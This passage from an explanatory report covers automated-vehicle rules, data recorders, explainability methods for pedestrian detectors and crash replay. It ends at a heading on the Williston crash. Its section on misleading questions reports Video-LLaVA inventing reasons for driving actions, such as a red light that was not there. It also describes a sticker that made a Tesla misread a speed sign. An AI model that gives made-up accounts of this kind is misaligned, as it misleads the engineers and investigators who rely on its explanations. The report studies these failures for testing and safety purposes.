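The new rules probably contain no general duty to explain individual driving decisions. NHTSA's and Sidley's outlines of GTR 26 mention none, and GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the guidance document that GRVA submitted on 13 November 2026 doesn't either. That summary lists subjects such as driving performance, safety management, test environments, the structure of safety cases and monitoring. The guidance is unlikely to contain such a duty anyway, since GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the May draft as explaining the requirements without adding new ones. A summary can leave out a clause, but later proposals to amend the rules also suggest that the duty is missing.

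One of these proposals concerns the moment when a driver takes back control. Under the January draft, a car must indicate at once whether an attempt to switch on automated driving has succeeded or failed, but it doesn't have to give a reason. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed requiring a reason in one case of switching it off, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the car begins to hand over control and then cancels because the person isn't ready, it would have to tell them promptly that it has cancelled and why. A message such as "Still driving, please watch the road" would be short enough to take in and would reach someone who can act on it. The proposal suggests that the rules don't already require cars to explain their decisions.

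After an incident, the maker's duty to investigate is the closest thing to a requirement to explain the car's decisions. An authority that receives a report of a car failing to yield will presumably want to know the cause, and it can review the safety case if the maker has no convincing answer. The car must also carry a data recorder, and the maker must supply the information needed to interpret its data. None of these rules requires the maker to build software whose decisions it can trace.

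### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

Japan raised that problem at a UN working group in October 2026. In its paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, Japan recognises that end-to-end models respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned about limited visibility into how they make decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the root cause of an accident.

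All of these would affect the safety case for the pedestrian crossing. A strict end-to-end model has no object list, so the company could show that the car stopped for the dummy but would struggle to show separately that the car recognised a person at 39 metres. The company could describe the speed rule as something the car usually does, but could not point to it in the software.

To replay a failure exactly, engineers need any random numbers the driving model used. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, for example, starts each path from random numbers. If the car didn't store them, the same recording may produce a different path, and the replayed car may stop where the real one did not. Engineers could run the scene a thousand times to estimate how often the car fails, but they could not be sure of reproducing its original decision.

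Without knowing the root cause, they can still retrain the model on more crossings and test it again. The failure may disappear, but they won't know whether they have removed its cause or only trained the car to handle similar-looking scenes.

Japan has not yet proposed a specific requirement. It wants the group to identify and discuss the issues, including whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, before considering amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's mandate foresees at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. In the meantime, companies can seek approval for end-to-end cars under the present text.

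### Judging behaviour whatever the technology

Many in the industry would prefer no special rules for any kind of software. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants regulators to set safety objectives and let manufacturers decide how to meet them. It quotes the draft's commitment to being "performance based and technology neutral". In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research there, praised the neutral approach because common rules prevent fragmented national ones.

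There are good reasons for this view. A pedestrian is equally safe whether the car stopped because of an entry in an object list or a pattern in a network. A modular car may also contain a perception network that nobody fully understands. A rule for end-to-end systems would also have to define them, which is difficult because many designs are hybrids. A company could evade a crude definition by adding an object list that its planner ignores.

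But the authority can't judge a car by its behaviour alone, because nobody can observe before launch how often it will kill someone. The authority therefore has to rely partly on an argument about the design. The maker of a strict end-to-end model can say less about its design, even if its car drives better. It can partly make up for this with more simulation, a narrower ODD or a separate safety system that overrides the model. Heat maps and similar techniques may also provide some evidence about the model itself.

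In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating the company instead. The proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require a management system for AI that covers training data, development, testing, changes and monitoring. This would avoid AI-specific tests and reapproval of each updated model. That would be convenient for regulators but risky, because retraining a network to fix its behaviour at one kind of junction can change how it drives everywhere else. An audit can confirm that the company has a procedure for catching such changes, but only new tests can show that the procedure worked.

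Authorities could address Japan's concern about root causes without a rule about architecture by requiring every maker, whatever its software, to reproduce a serious failure and identify the cause well enough to correct it. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation recommended something similar in 2022. Makers of modular systems would often find this easier, but the maker of an end-to-end model could comply by storing everything needed for an exact replay, changing one feature of the scene at a time until the car behaves correctly, and testing the repair on thousands of variations.

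## Explanation methods as test evidence before release

Before releasing a car, engineers can spend weeks studying a decision that it may have a tenth of a second to make on the road. They can run a neural network thousands of times on one picture, altering the picture or the network, and compare the results.

The robotaxi company that had to recognise people at 39 metres would use a pedestrian detector. This network draws boxes around objects in a camera picture and gives each box a score from 0 to 1 for "person". A high score shows that the detector found someone, but it doesn't show which part of the picture produced the score. Engineers can investigate that with heat maps, concept tests and edited scenes.

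### Heat maps

A heat map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the score S(x) for picture x. For every pixel, a computer calculates ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Pixels with large values appear bright on the map.

D-RISE, a method for object detectors, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, applied it to pictures cropped around a pedestrian. The program divides the crop into a grid of eight by eight cells, hides each cell with a probability of one half, and runs the detector on what remains. It repeats this 2,000 times and combines the masks:

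map = (1/Np) Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ

Here N is the number of masks, p is the chance that a cell stays visible, Mᵢ is one mask (1 where the picture is visible, 0 where it is hidden), and f is the detector's response to the masked picture. A cell is bright if the detector usually found the person when that cell was visible.

A saliency map that shows a pedestrian as bright and the van beside them as dark suggests that the detector relies on the person, but only if the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods by replacing a trained network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random ones. Maps made with plain gradients or GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps made with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, although the network could no longer recognise anything.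 They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. Since a pedestrian has a clear outline, such a map can highlight the pedestrian whether or not the network recognises people.

Those networks classified whole pictures. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated the test on three object detectors with four heat-map methods and found that the result depended more on the detector than on the method. On their scale, where higher is better, EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method, while Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two methods and 1 with the other two. The exact scores mean little, because they judged the maps by eye on 15 detections. Still, the variation between detectors means that a company has to repeat the test on its own.

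A map can pass this test and still highlight the wrong pixels. To check for that, researchers usually delete the map's brightest pixels first and plot how the detector's response falls. A small area under the curve is supposed to mean that the map is faithful. Florez-Zela tested this measure on 600 pedestrians from two driving datasets and found that the area correlated strongly with the strength of the original detection (0.70 in one dataset and 0.82 in the other). If the detector is barely sure of a pedestrian, its response starts low, so the area is small even if the map is poor. Explanations would therefore score best for the pedestrians the detector almost missed.

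Even among detections of similar, mid-range strength, the heat maps were less faithful on one dataset than on the other. A company that has checked its heat maps in one city therefore can't assume they will be as faithful in another.

The method also can only explain detections that the detector has made. Of the 6,000 pedestrians that Florez-Zela sampled from each dataset, the detector failed to locate 27 per cent in one and 21 per cent in the other. These missed pedestrians matter most to a safety case, but the method could not produce heat maps for them, so the study left them out.

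### Testing for a named concept

If a heat map is bright where a pedestrian stands on a zebra crossing, it is hard to tell whether the detector is responding to the stripes or to the person's feet. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, devised a test for concepts that an engineer can name, called TCAV. (This is Been Kim, who also worked on the test with random weights, and not the Kim who trained a network to comment on driving.) A test for stripes would work like this:

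1. The engineer collects pictures of empty striped crossings and random street pictures without stripes.
2. The detector processes them all, and a computer records the activity of one layer of the network as a list of numbers for each picture.
3. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups. The direction from "no stripes" to "stripes" is the concept vector, v.
4. For each picture of a pedestrian, the computer calculates ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activity and h is the person score that follows from it. If the result is positive, a little more "stripes" would raise the score.
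5. The TCAV score is the share of pedestrian pictures with a positive result.

If the classifier succeeds in step 3, the network registers stripes, which is harmless. The last two steps test whether stripes affect the detection of people. A TCAV score of 0.9 would mean that stripes raise the person score in nine pictures out of ten.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the test, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. Even then, the vector may not represent what its name suggests. When they used their "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. If the engineer photographed all the crossings in sunshine, the "stripes" vector might partly represent sunshine. The TCAV score also doesn't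 measure the size of the effect, so a score of 0.9 could come from an influence too weak to change any detection. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) showed that concept tests can also be manipulated.

Engineers can only test concepts that they think of. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, avoided this limit by training a second network to split the internal activity of an end-to-end driving model into features, without naming any in advance. Some features responded when the researchers edited traffic lights or stop signs in the picture. Turning single features up or down steadily changed the planned path, for example by adding more curving or braking.

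### Scenes with one change

The scene editing that Manalu's group used on driving models also works for a detector. To test the effect of stripes, an engineer paints them out and leaves the pedestrian in the scene.

Atakishiyev and colleagues trace this approach in driving from early work that removed single objects, which could turn "Stop" into "Go", to later programs that restyle a whole scene or move the objects in it. *SAFE* (2023) reports that fading out the car ahead changed a model's decision from "Stop" to "Go", and interprets this as a sign that the model had learned to focus on relevant features. That conclusion goes a little too far. The result shows that the car ahead was necessary for the decision to stop in that scene, but a model that stopped for any large dark shape would also have switched to "Go".

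A good set of edits includes some that should make no difference. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed vehicles ahead, inserted pedestrians and changed the weather and lighting. Their model's internal representation of the scene responded strongly to edits that alter the right driving decision and much less to changes in appearance.

The edits can go wrong. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), an AI image editor left some vehicles in the scene when it should have removed them all. It also failed to turn a sunny sky cloudy, and moved or recoloured vehicles when it should have changed only the weather. If an editor paints out the stripes but also blurs the pedestrian's legs, a tester can't tell whether removing the stripes lowered the score. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual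 Testing* (2026), a program checks edits automatically by marking the region that should change, then requiring enough change inside it and very little outside.

Realistic edits can still fail to reveal a fault. Gagvani's team used a program that wrote edits to suit each scene, for instance adding pedestrians only where a crossing was visible. Those edits could not show whether a detector misses people away from crossings.

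### Right for the wrong reason

These methods are most valuable for finding a network that gives correct answers for a reason that won't always hold. Gagvani and colleagues, for example, cite two studies in which a car's own past motion was enough to score well on benchmarks that compare planned paths with recorded driving. A car going straight usually keeps going straight, so a planner can score well without using any data about the road.

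The researchers checked their own model by combining 9,000 camera pictures with different routes and past movements. The picture alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the model's features, and its combination with the other inputs accounted for a further 18.5 per cent. The model therefore uses its camera, although these percentages depend on which routes and movements the researchers chose.

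An invented example shows how the methods could work together on the pedestrian detector. The company has 10,000 test pictures of pedestrians, most of them recorded at marked crossings, and the detector finds 97.6 per cent of the people. The engineers make heat maps with a method that passed the test with random weights, and the crossing's stripes are often as bright as the person. The TCAV score for stripes is 0.9. Since either result could be misleading, the engineers edit 200 of the pictures.

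| Test pictures | Pedestrians | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 crossing pictures, unedited | 200 | 198 (99%) |
| The same, with the stripes painted out | 200 | 142 (71%) |
| The same, with a patch of plain road repainted | 200 | 196 (98%) |
| All original pictures at marked crossings | 9,500 | 9,405 (99%) |
| All original pictures elsewhere | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Repainting plain road makes almost no difference, so the editing itself isn't the cause. The engineers then divide the original pictures by whether there is a marked crossing, and find that the detector misses three in ten people where there isn't one. The average detection rate hid this because so few of the pictures came from such places. In a district where half of all pedestrians cross away from markings, the detector would find only 84.5 per cent of pedestrians. The engineers can now retrain it on more pictures of people crossing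 away from markings and test it on new recordings.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the methods would find such a fault, using networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different proportion of wrong captions for each network. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people looked at heat maps instead and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

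A company could run a similar trial on its own methods. Omeiza and Kunze list "data staining", which means planting a known flaw in the training data, among the ways to test faithfulness. Engineers could train a copy of the detector on pictures in which every pedestrian has a small yellow mark, then see which methods reveal that the copy depends on the mark. If a method misses a flaw they planted, they have little reason to rely on it to find flaws they don't know about.

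### Misleading questions

Asking a language model about a scene is easier than any of these methods. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) tried this with Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos. They chose six driving scenes of 4 to 12 seconds and asked one question about each.

The model correctly answered ordinary questions about what the car was doing in three scenes recorded from real driving, but its answers were wrong in all three scenes from a simulator. In the first simulated scene, the car was turning right. When asked why it was turning left, the model answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. In the second, which had no traffic lights, a leading question caused the model to report a red light. In the third, the car drove through a red light, and the model's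 explanation was that the light had turned green.

The experiment is too small to show how often this happens. It also can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the simulator, because every difficult question was about a simulated scene. And like LINGO-1, Video-LLaVA was commenting on cars it didn't drive. Still, the errors matter for testing, because an engineer who already suspects a cause tends to ask leading questions and may get a made-up confirmation. Atakishiyev and colleagues want such a system to correct a false premise or decline to answer. A company can test for this by asking questions whose premises it knows are false.

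The same paper uses three case studies to argue that explanations can make driving safer. The first is live monitoring, where a display explains the car's actions and passengers can press an emergency button. The second concerns failures. Researchers from the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 and accelerated. A message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have revealed the error. The third is the Molly problem, which the paper divides into questions about the time before, during and after the collision.

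These cases are arguments for explanation and don't test whether explanations reduce harm. The sticker example is the strongest, but it supports explanations for engineers more than for passengers. An engineer on a test track knows the true speed limit and has time to compare it with the explanation, whereas a passenger may have missed the sign.

Atakishiyev and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Cui and colleagues applied SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a decision among a model's inputs, to a model that follows the car in front. The distance between the two cars and their forward speeds mattered most, so Atakishiyev's group suggests that developers could drop the sideways speeds from the inputs. That would be risky outside the experiment because sideways speed, which matters little while one car follows another in a lane, matters a great deal when a car cuts in.

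### What explanations add to a safety argument

Good test results alone may not show which of two networks is safer to use. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, illustrate this with two networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. They were 86.5 and 87.1 per cent accurate, a difference of one or two patients among the 231 in the test. An explanation method showed that the slightly less accurate network gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity and more to things a doctor would consider, such as depth of breathing. The other network gave more weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn that ignoring such characteristics doesn't make a network fair, but a regulator could ask the developer about the differences.

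Explanation methods give approximate and partial accounts, and they create unjustified trust if a company presents those accounts as exact. They also cannot justify a decision. A heat map might show that the pedestrian detector relies heavily on legs, but people have to decide whether that is acceptable when some pedestrians use wheelchairs. People also have to defend the choice of training data and the number of needless stops they accept to miss fewer pedestrians.

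McDermid and colleagues expect assurance to rely more on explainability over time, partly because tests of machine learning are unlikely to become as rigorous as tests of conventional software. That is plausible, but less rigorous tests don't make the explanations more reliable.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a safety argument that uses an explainable monitor to deal with long runs of missed detections. In its example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracking software drops the vehicle after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A detector that missed one picture in ten at random would almost never miss fourteen in a row. But glare or darkness can affect all fourteen pictures, so the average miss rate is a poor guide to this risk. A monitor that recognises when the detector has become unreliable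 could help, provided the company also tests the monitor.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, cites it alongside SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system with a complete published safety case. A company still has to show that its heat maps depend on its own detector, whichever specification it follows.

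### Explanation or more testing

Some researchers consider explanation necessary for assurance, while others would rather test behaviour more widely. Medicine has the same dispute. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

Behavioural tests produce failure rates, which heat maps can't. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) makes these tests more thorough by testing pedestrian detection separately in different difficult conditions, so that an average doesn't obscure poor performance in any of them. The conditions include darkness, glare, motion blur, dense crowds, distant pedestrians and people partly hidden by vehicles.

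However, none of these six conditions would separate people on marked crossings from people elsewhere. The engineers could have a computer divide the test pictures in hundreds of ways, but someone would have to label every picture for every condition. With 300 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about fifteen would look like faults by chance. Heat maps and concept tests can narrow the search, and edited scenes also test the system's behaviour directly.

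It is better to treat an explanation as a reason to run a particular test, and to put the result of that test in the safety case. An approval authority would learn more from 500 new recordings of people crossing away from markings than from 500 heat maps, although the heat maps might have shown that those recordings were needed. A lucky or very thorough tester could find the same faults without an explanation, so it is too strong to call explanation necessary.

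## What an automated vehicle must record

Engineers can apply heat maps and scene edits to a real crash as well as to a test picture, but only if the car stored its sensor data. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary standard from an engineering association, notes that without a human driver, the automated driving system "could be the only witness" of a collision.

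UN rules provide for two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder (EDR), which many ordinary cars already have, stores a few seconds of vehicle data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the ADS was active and certain events in its operation. DSSADs first became compulsory in 2021, for lane-keeping systems, and the regulations of June 2026 require a much fuller version.

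### What each recorder holds

UN Regulation 160 covers event data recorders (EDRs) in cars. An EDR saves its data if an airbag fires or if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The data include the car's speed over the previous five seconds and the use of the brake and accelerator. The regulation excludes location, date, time and information about the driver. It doesn't require makers to add sensors, so an EDR need not record anything the car can't already measure.

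Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. An activated system is in "primary control" of the vehicle, according to Lexploria's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), so the regulation requires a record of when the system was active. This first DSSAD is a list of events, with a new entry whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to one second and, where relevant, a reason, which for a switch-off might be that the driver turned the wheel. The list contains no speeds, pictures or reasons for ordinary driving decisions.

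The 2026 version adds a second layer of recording. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a list of time-stamped events, including activation, departures from the operational design domain and the car's response when it can't continue. A trigger such as a collision also makes the recorder save a time series of the car's movements and information from its sensors. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a correction in April 2026 made pictures mandatory in this series, from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* lists the requirements as Annex 8 of Regulation 185 and Annex 6 of GTR 26.

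The maker can store the data in the car or elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. If the car has manual controls, its display must show when someone switched the ADS on or off, although data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, expect the rules to set a minimum storage period and require protection against tampering. They work for TRL, a British transport research company that advised the Department for Transport on what the recorder should hold.

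### A cyclist at dusk

In a hypothetical crash, a car is driving itself at 40 km/h along a city street at dusk while the person in the driver's seat reads. A cyclist approaches from a side road. The software detects the cyclist three seconds before the collision but predicts that they will stop at the junction. The car brakes only half a second before the impact and hits the cyclist at 27 km/h.

At first, an investigator knows none of this. For comparison, suppose the car has all three recorders, although Regulation 157 doesn't apply to streets with cyclists.

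| Question | EDR | DSSAD for lane-keeping (2021) | DSSAD of the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the ADS driving? | No answer | Yes | Yes |
| When did the crash happen? | No answer | Date and time, to within a second | Date and time |
| When did the car brake, and how hard? | Half a second before, if the EDR saved anything | No answer | Half a second before, and how hard |
| What was in view? | No answer | No answer | Pictures covering 14 seconds |
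| Did the software detect the cyclist? | No answer | No answer | Probably, from data on detected objects |
| What did it expect the cyclist to do? | No answer | No answer | Apparently no answer |
| Why did it brake so late? | No answer | No answer | Only by inference |

The EDR may well be empty. Chen and Hynd warn that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger one, and a rough calculation shows why. If the car weighs 1,900 kg, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg and end up moving at the car's speed, the impact slows the car by

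27 × 90 / (1,900 + 90) ≈ 1.2 km/h

Hard braking slows the car by about another 4 km/h in 150 milliseconds, which still leaves the total below the 8 km/h threshold. Unless the car has a device such as a pop-up bonnet that fires to protect pedestrians, the EDR may save no data from a crash that breaks the cyclist's leg. The DSSAD has a similar weakness, because the car has to detect the collision before it can save the time series.

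Either DSSAD would show whether the car or the person in the driver's seat was driving. Chen and Hynd explain that in Great Britain, if the car was driving itself, this would establish that the company behind it is liable and the person is not. Liability is less certain if the person grabbed the wheel just before the impact, because an investigator relying on a clock accurate to one second could misplace the takeover by 11 metres.

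The 2026 recorder also partly shows what the car perceived. An investigator who sees a cyclist in the pictures may wrongly assume that the software detected them too, so the data on detected objects are better evidence. If those data include the cyclist three seconds before the impact, a failure to detect them doesn't explain why the car braked late. If the braking data also rule out weak brakes, the software either predicted that the cyclist would stop, or predicted that they would cross and still planned to drive on. The required record probably can't show which. Chen and Hynd themselves describe the time series as answering "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?".

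Recording even this much requires the software to have a list of objects, which a strict end-to-end model lacks. Its maker could add a separate detector to supply the recorder, but the objects it detected might have had no influence on the driving.

### What governments and industry negotiated

The 2019 mandate of the UN group that designed the recorders, quoted in Doherty (2021), called for data that can "establish the cause of any crash" as well as the status of the system and the driver. By September 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022), the group had chosen a narrower main purpose for the DSSAD, which was to monitor overall safety and identify when the ADS was in control. Others could use the data to decide liability, but the group would not design the recorder primarily for that.

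The details took much longer. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists 120 documents from 2025, including papers from Germany and the European Commission about which objects to record, and a Commission proposal on end-to-end systems. At a session in February 2026, the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly proposed text on detected objects and the precision of the data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group approved definitions at the same session.

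Carmakers and parts suppliers took part through their associations, OICA and CLEPA. One dispute between industry and regulators was over how often the next generation of EDRs should take measurements. Regulators wanted ten measurements a second to help reconstruct accidents, while industry preferred two because of the work involved in recording ten. The group adopted ten in March 2026. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between measurements at that rate, compared with 6.9 metres at two a second. With only two measurements a second, half a second of braking in the cyclist's crash might appear in a single measurement, which wouldn't show how the braking developed.

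The length of the recording matters too. The Department for Transport gave the group an example from an American crash investigation in which a car alerted the driver for five seconds, then for eight, and then told the driver to hold the wheel. A recording that began seven seconds before the crash would have missed the start of that sequence. A few on-off signals take up almost no memory, even in a long recording, and the industry bodies accept long recordings for some data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that OICA and CLEPA proposed that future EDRs store drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before a collision and distraction warnings from the last 240.

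Setting a trigger for near misses proved harder. In late 2025 the Commission proposed that the DSSAD should also save data when the time to collision became very short. Time to collision is the time until two road users would meet if they carried on as they were. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 20 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds. OICA and CLEPA submitted a position paper, and SAE commented on the thresholds. In its last paper of the year, the Commission considered a "Euclidean" and a "predicted" version of the trigger.

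The Euclidean version presumably divides the straight-line distance between two road users by the speed at which it shrinks. That would cover a cyclist coming from the side, but also many harmless encounters. For a car travelling at speed v towards a waiting cyclist, x metres ahead and y metres to the side of its path, the result is

TTC = (x² + y²) / (xv)

with a lowest value of 2y/v. At 10 metres per second and a sideways distance of 1.5 metres, it falls to 0.3 seconds, although the two never touch. A trigger set at one second would save a "near miss" every time a car passed someone waiting at the kerb.

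A version based on predicted paths would avoid most of these false alarms. But if it used the car's own predictions, a wrong prediction could cause both the driving and the recording to fail. The software in the example predicted that the cyclist would stop, so it would not have predicted a collision until very late. If the cyclist had swerved away in time, the car might have saved no record of a serious error. Neither version would work for a cyclist the car never detected.

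The group moved near misses to a second phase of work. In March 2026 its members still wanted to clarify the concepts and establish what recording them would contribute to safety. By then Japan had proposed additional data elements for the second phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the Commission had submitted a plan for it.

Lorries raise a further problem because they hardly slow when they hit a cyclist. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) rejects sudden deceleration as a trigger because it is too sensitive for recordings that have to last several months. Ordinary hard braking would presumably fill the memory. The two associations consider a detected collision, supplemented by airbag deployment or a new independent trigger, the only workable basis for triggering a recording.

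The group did not settle whether memory must survive a fire, or what an EDR in an automated car should store beyond the DSSAD's data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a new EDR group is due to meet for the first time on 30 November 2026 and would take up both questions under a mandate proposed by the Netherlands. The group on automated driving will take over the DSSAD, and the United Kingdom has already asked there how recording should work after a car leaves its operational design domain. Sweden has asked whether the older lane-keeping rule will get the new provisions.

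### Recording what the software expected

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting every robot and autonomous system with a richer recorder, modelled on the flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant data about the machine's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why it caused an accident. In the car that hit the cyclist, the internal data could include the forecast that the cyclist would stop.

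The British Standards Institution's digital commentary driving would produce a similar record for a different purpose. It is named after spoken commentary like that of the London driving instructor whom Omeiza's group recorded. An automated car would continuously report, as data, what it perceives and intends. Three seconds before the crash, it might have reported "cyclist, right, 33 metres, expected to stop; keep speed".

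Such a report would answer the question that the UN recorders leave open. Because the car would make it before anyone knew there would be a crash, neither the company nor the software could adapt it to the outcome. Assessors could also use these reports without a crash, by comparing thousands of them with recordings of the same streets to find out how often cyclists rode on when the car expected them to stop. ITU (2022) proposes similar real-time monitoring, which would look for collisions and for deterioration in the software's awareness of its surroundings, evaluation of risk and decisions.

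How far an investigator can trust the report depends on how it was produced. In a modular system, a program can copy "expected to stop" directly from the prediction software, which gives the planner the same forecast. A report written by a language model may be no more faithful than the driving models' written reasons. Replaying the crash is one way to check the report.

### Replaying a crash

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data back into the driving software and can then read results that the car never stored. A replay of the cyclist's crash could show the forecast directly. The engineers could also change the forecast to "will cross" and run the planner again. If the car now brakes two seconds before the point of impact, it stops about twelve metres short of the cyclist, so a correct forecast would have prevented the crash.

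This requires the raw sensor data, because the pictures that the DSSAD stores may differ from what the software received. Compression removes fine detail, which at dusk may be all that distinguishes a dark jacket from a hedge. The pictures also don't include measurements from radar or from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Engineers also need the software the car was running when it crashed. A company may update its cars several times between the crash and the investigation, and a newer version might brake in time. Regulation 157 already requires the recorder to identify the software version present at each event. The version number is useful only if the company has kept that version, along with its settings and maps, and can still run it.

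Even with all of this, the replay may differ from the original run:

- The software remembers what it saw earlier. If the recording starts seven seconds before the crash but the car had been tracking the cyclist for ten, the replay begins without that history.
- The car's computer may have been overloaded and skipped a camera picture. A faster computer in a laboratory will process every picture and may detect the cyclist sooner.
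- Some models use random numbers, which the car may not have stored.
- Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can matter. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run. The difference is almost always harmless, but it can push a detection score of 0.4999999 over a threshold of 0.5.

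Engineers can check the replay against the DSSAD's record. If both show the same objects at the same times, and the same braking, the replayed forecast is probably close to the original. If the replayed software detects the cyclist a second earlier than the car did, engineers shouldn't rely on the forecast until they know why. An independent record of a few intermediate results is therefore valuable even when the company has all the raw data.

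A replay also stops matching the recording once the car behaves differently. If the replayed car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded images show the street from positions the replayed car never reached. Engineers then have to simulate the rest, including how the cyclist would have reacted, so the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

### The cost of recording more

Raw data take up far more memory than any of the data the UN rules require. The figures below are rough estimates for a car with eight two-megapixel cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second.

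| Data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped events, 100 a day for six months | 0.4 MB |
| 200 measurements, ten times a second for 14 seconds | 0.1 MB |
| Compressed pictures, ten a second for 14 seconds | 28 MB |
| Digital commentary for a ten-hour day | 72 MB |
| Raw camera data for 14 seconds | 10 GB |
| Raw camera data for a ten-hour day | 26 TB |

Storing all raw data from every journey is impractical, but 10 GB per crash would fit on an ordinary memory card. The greater expense is protecting the memory from fire and impact in every car, when very few will ever have a serious crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation lists the DSSAD among the main costs of the new rules and complains that GTR 26 lacks a detailed comparison of costs and benefits. A commentary would need much less storage than the raw data, and it would include the forecast that matters most in the cyclist's case.

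Privacy is a stronger reason to limit recording. An EDR contains very little personal information because it omits the time, the place and the driver. The new DSSAD, however, stores pictures of whoever was on the street, and its list of events shows when someone was using the car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that GTR 26 gives access to "authorized entities" without defining them or the legal process they must follow, and it worries that location data could appear on the car's own screen. These are reasonable complaints about access but weaker arguments against recording, at least if only a collision triggers it. The privacy argument would be stronger with a sensitive near-miss trigger, because twenty false alarms a day would make each car save almost five minutes of street video.

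Makers also fear that the recordings could reveal trade secrets, and American makers fear that they could be used as evidence against them in court. A list of detected objects does reveal some information, such as how far away the car can detect objects at dusk, but much less than the software would. The company doesn't have to hand over the software for a replay. An inspector could keep a sealed copy of the car's data, watch the company's engineers run the replay on their own computers, and compare the results with the DSSAD's records.

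## The Williston and Tempe crashes: finding out why software failed

Two investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency for transport accidents, show how much explaining a software failure depends on the data the car stored. In 2016 a Tesla drove under a truck near Williston, Florida, and investigators never learned why its software had missed the truck. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and investigators could trace the software's errors to within a tenth of a second.

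NTSB investigators gather evidence, rule out causes one at a time and name a "probable cause", without deciding who is to blame. The board then makes recommendations, which nobody is legally bound to follow. US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have one less reason to withhold data.

### Williston: a truck missing from the data

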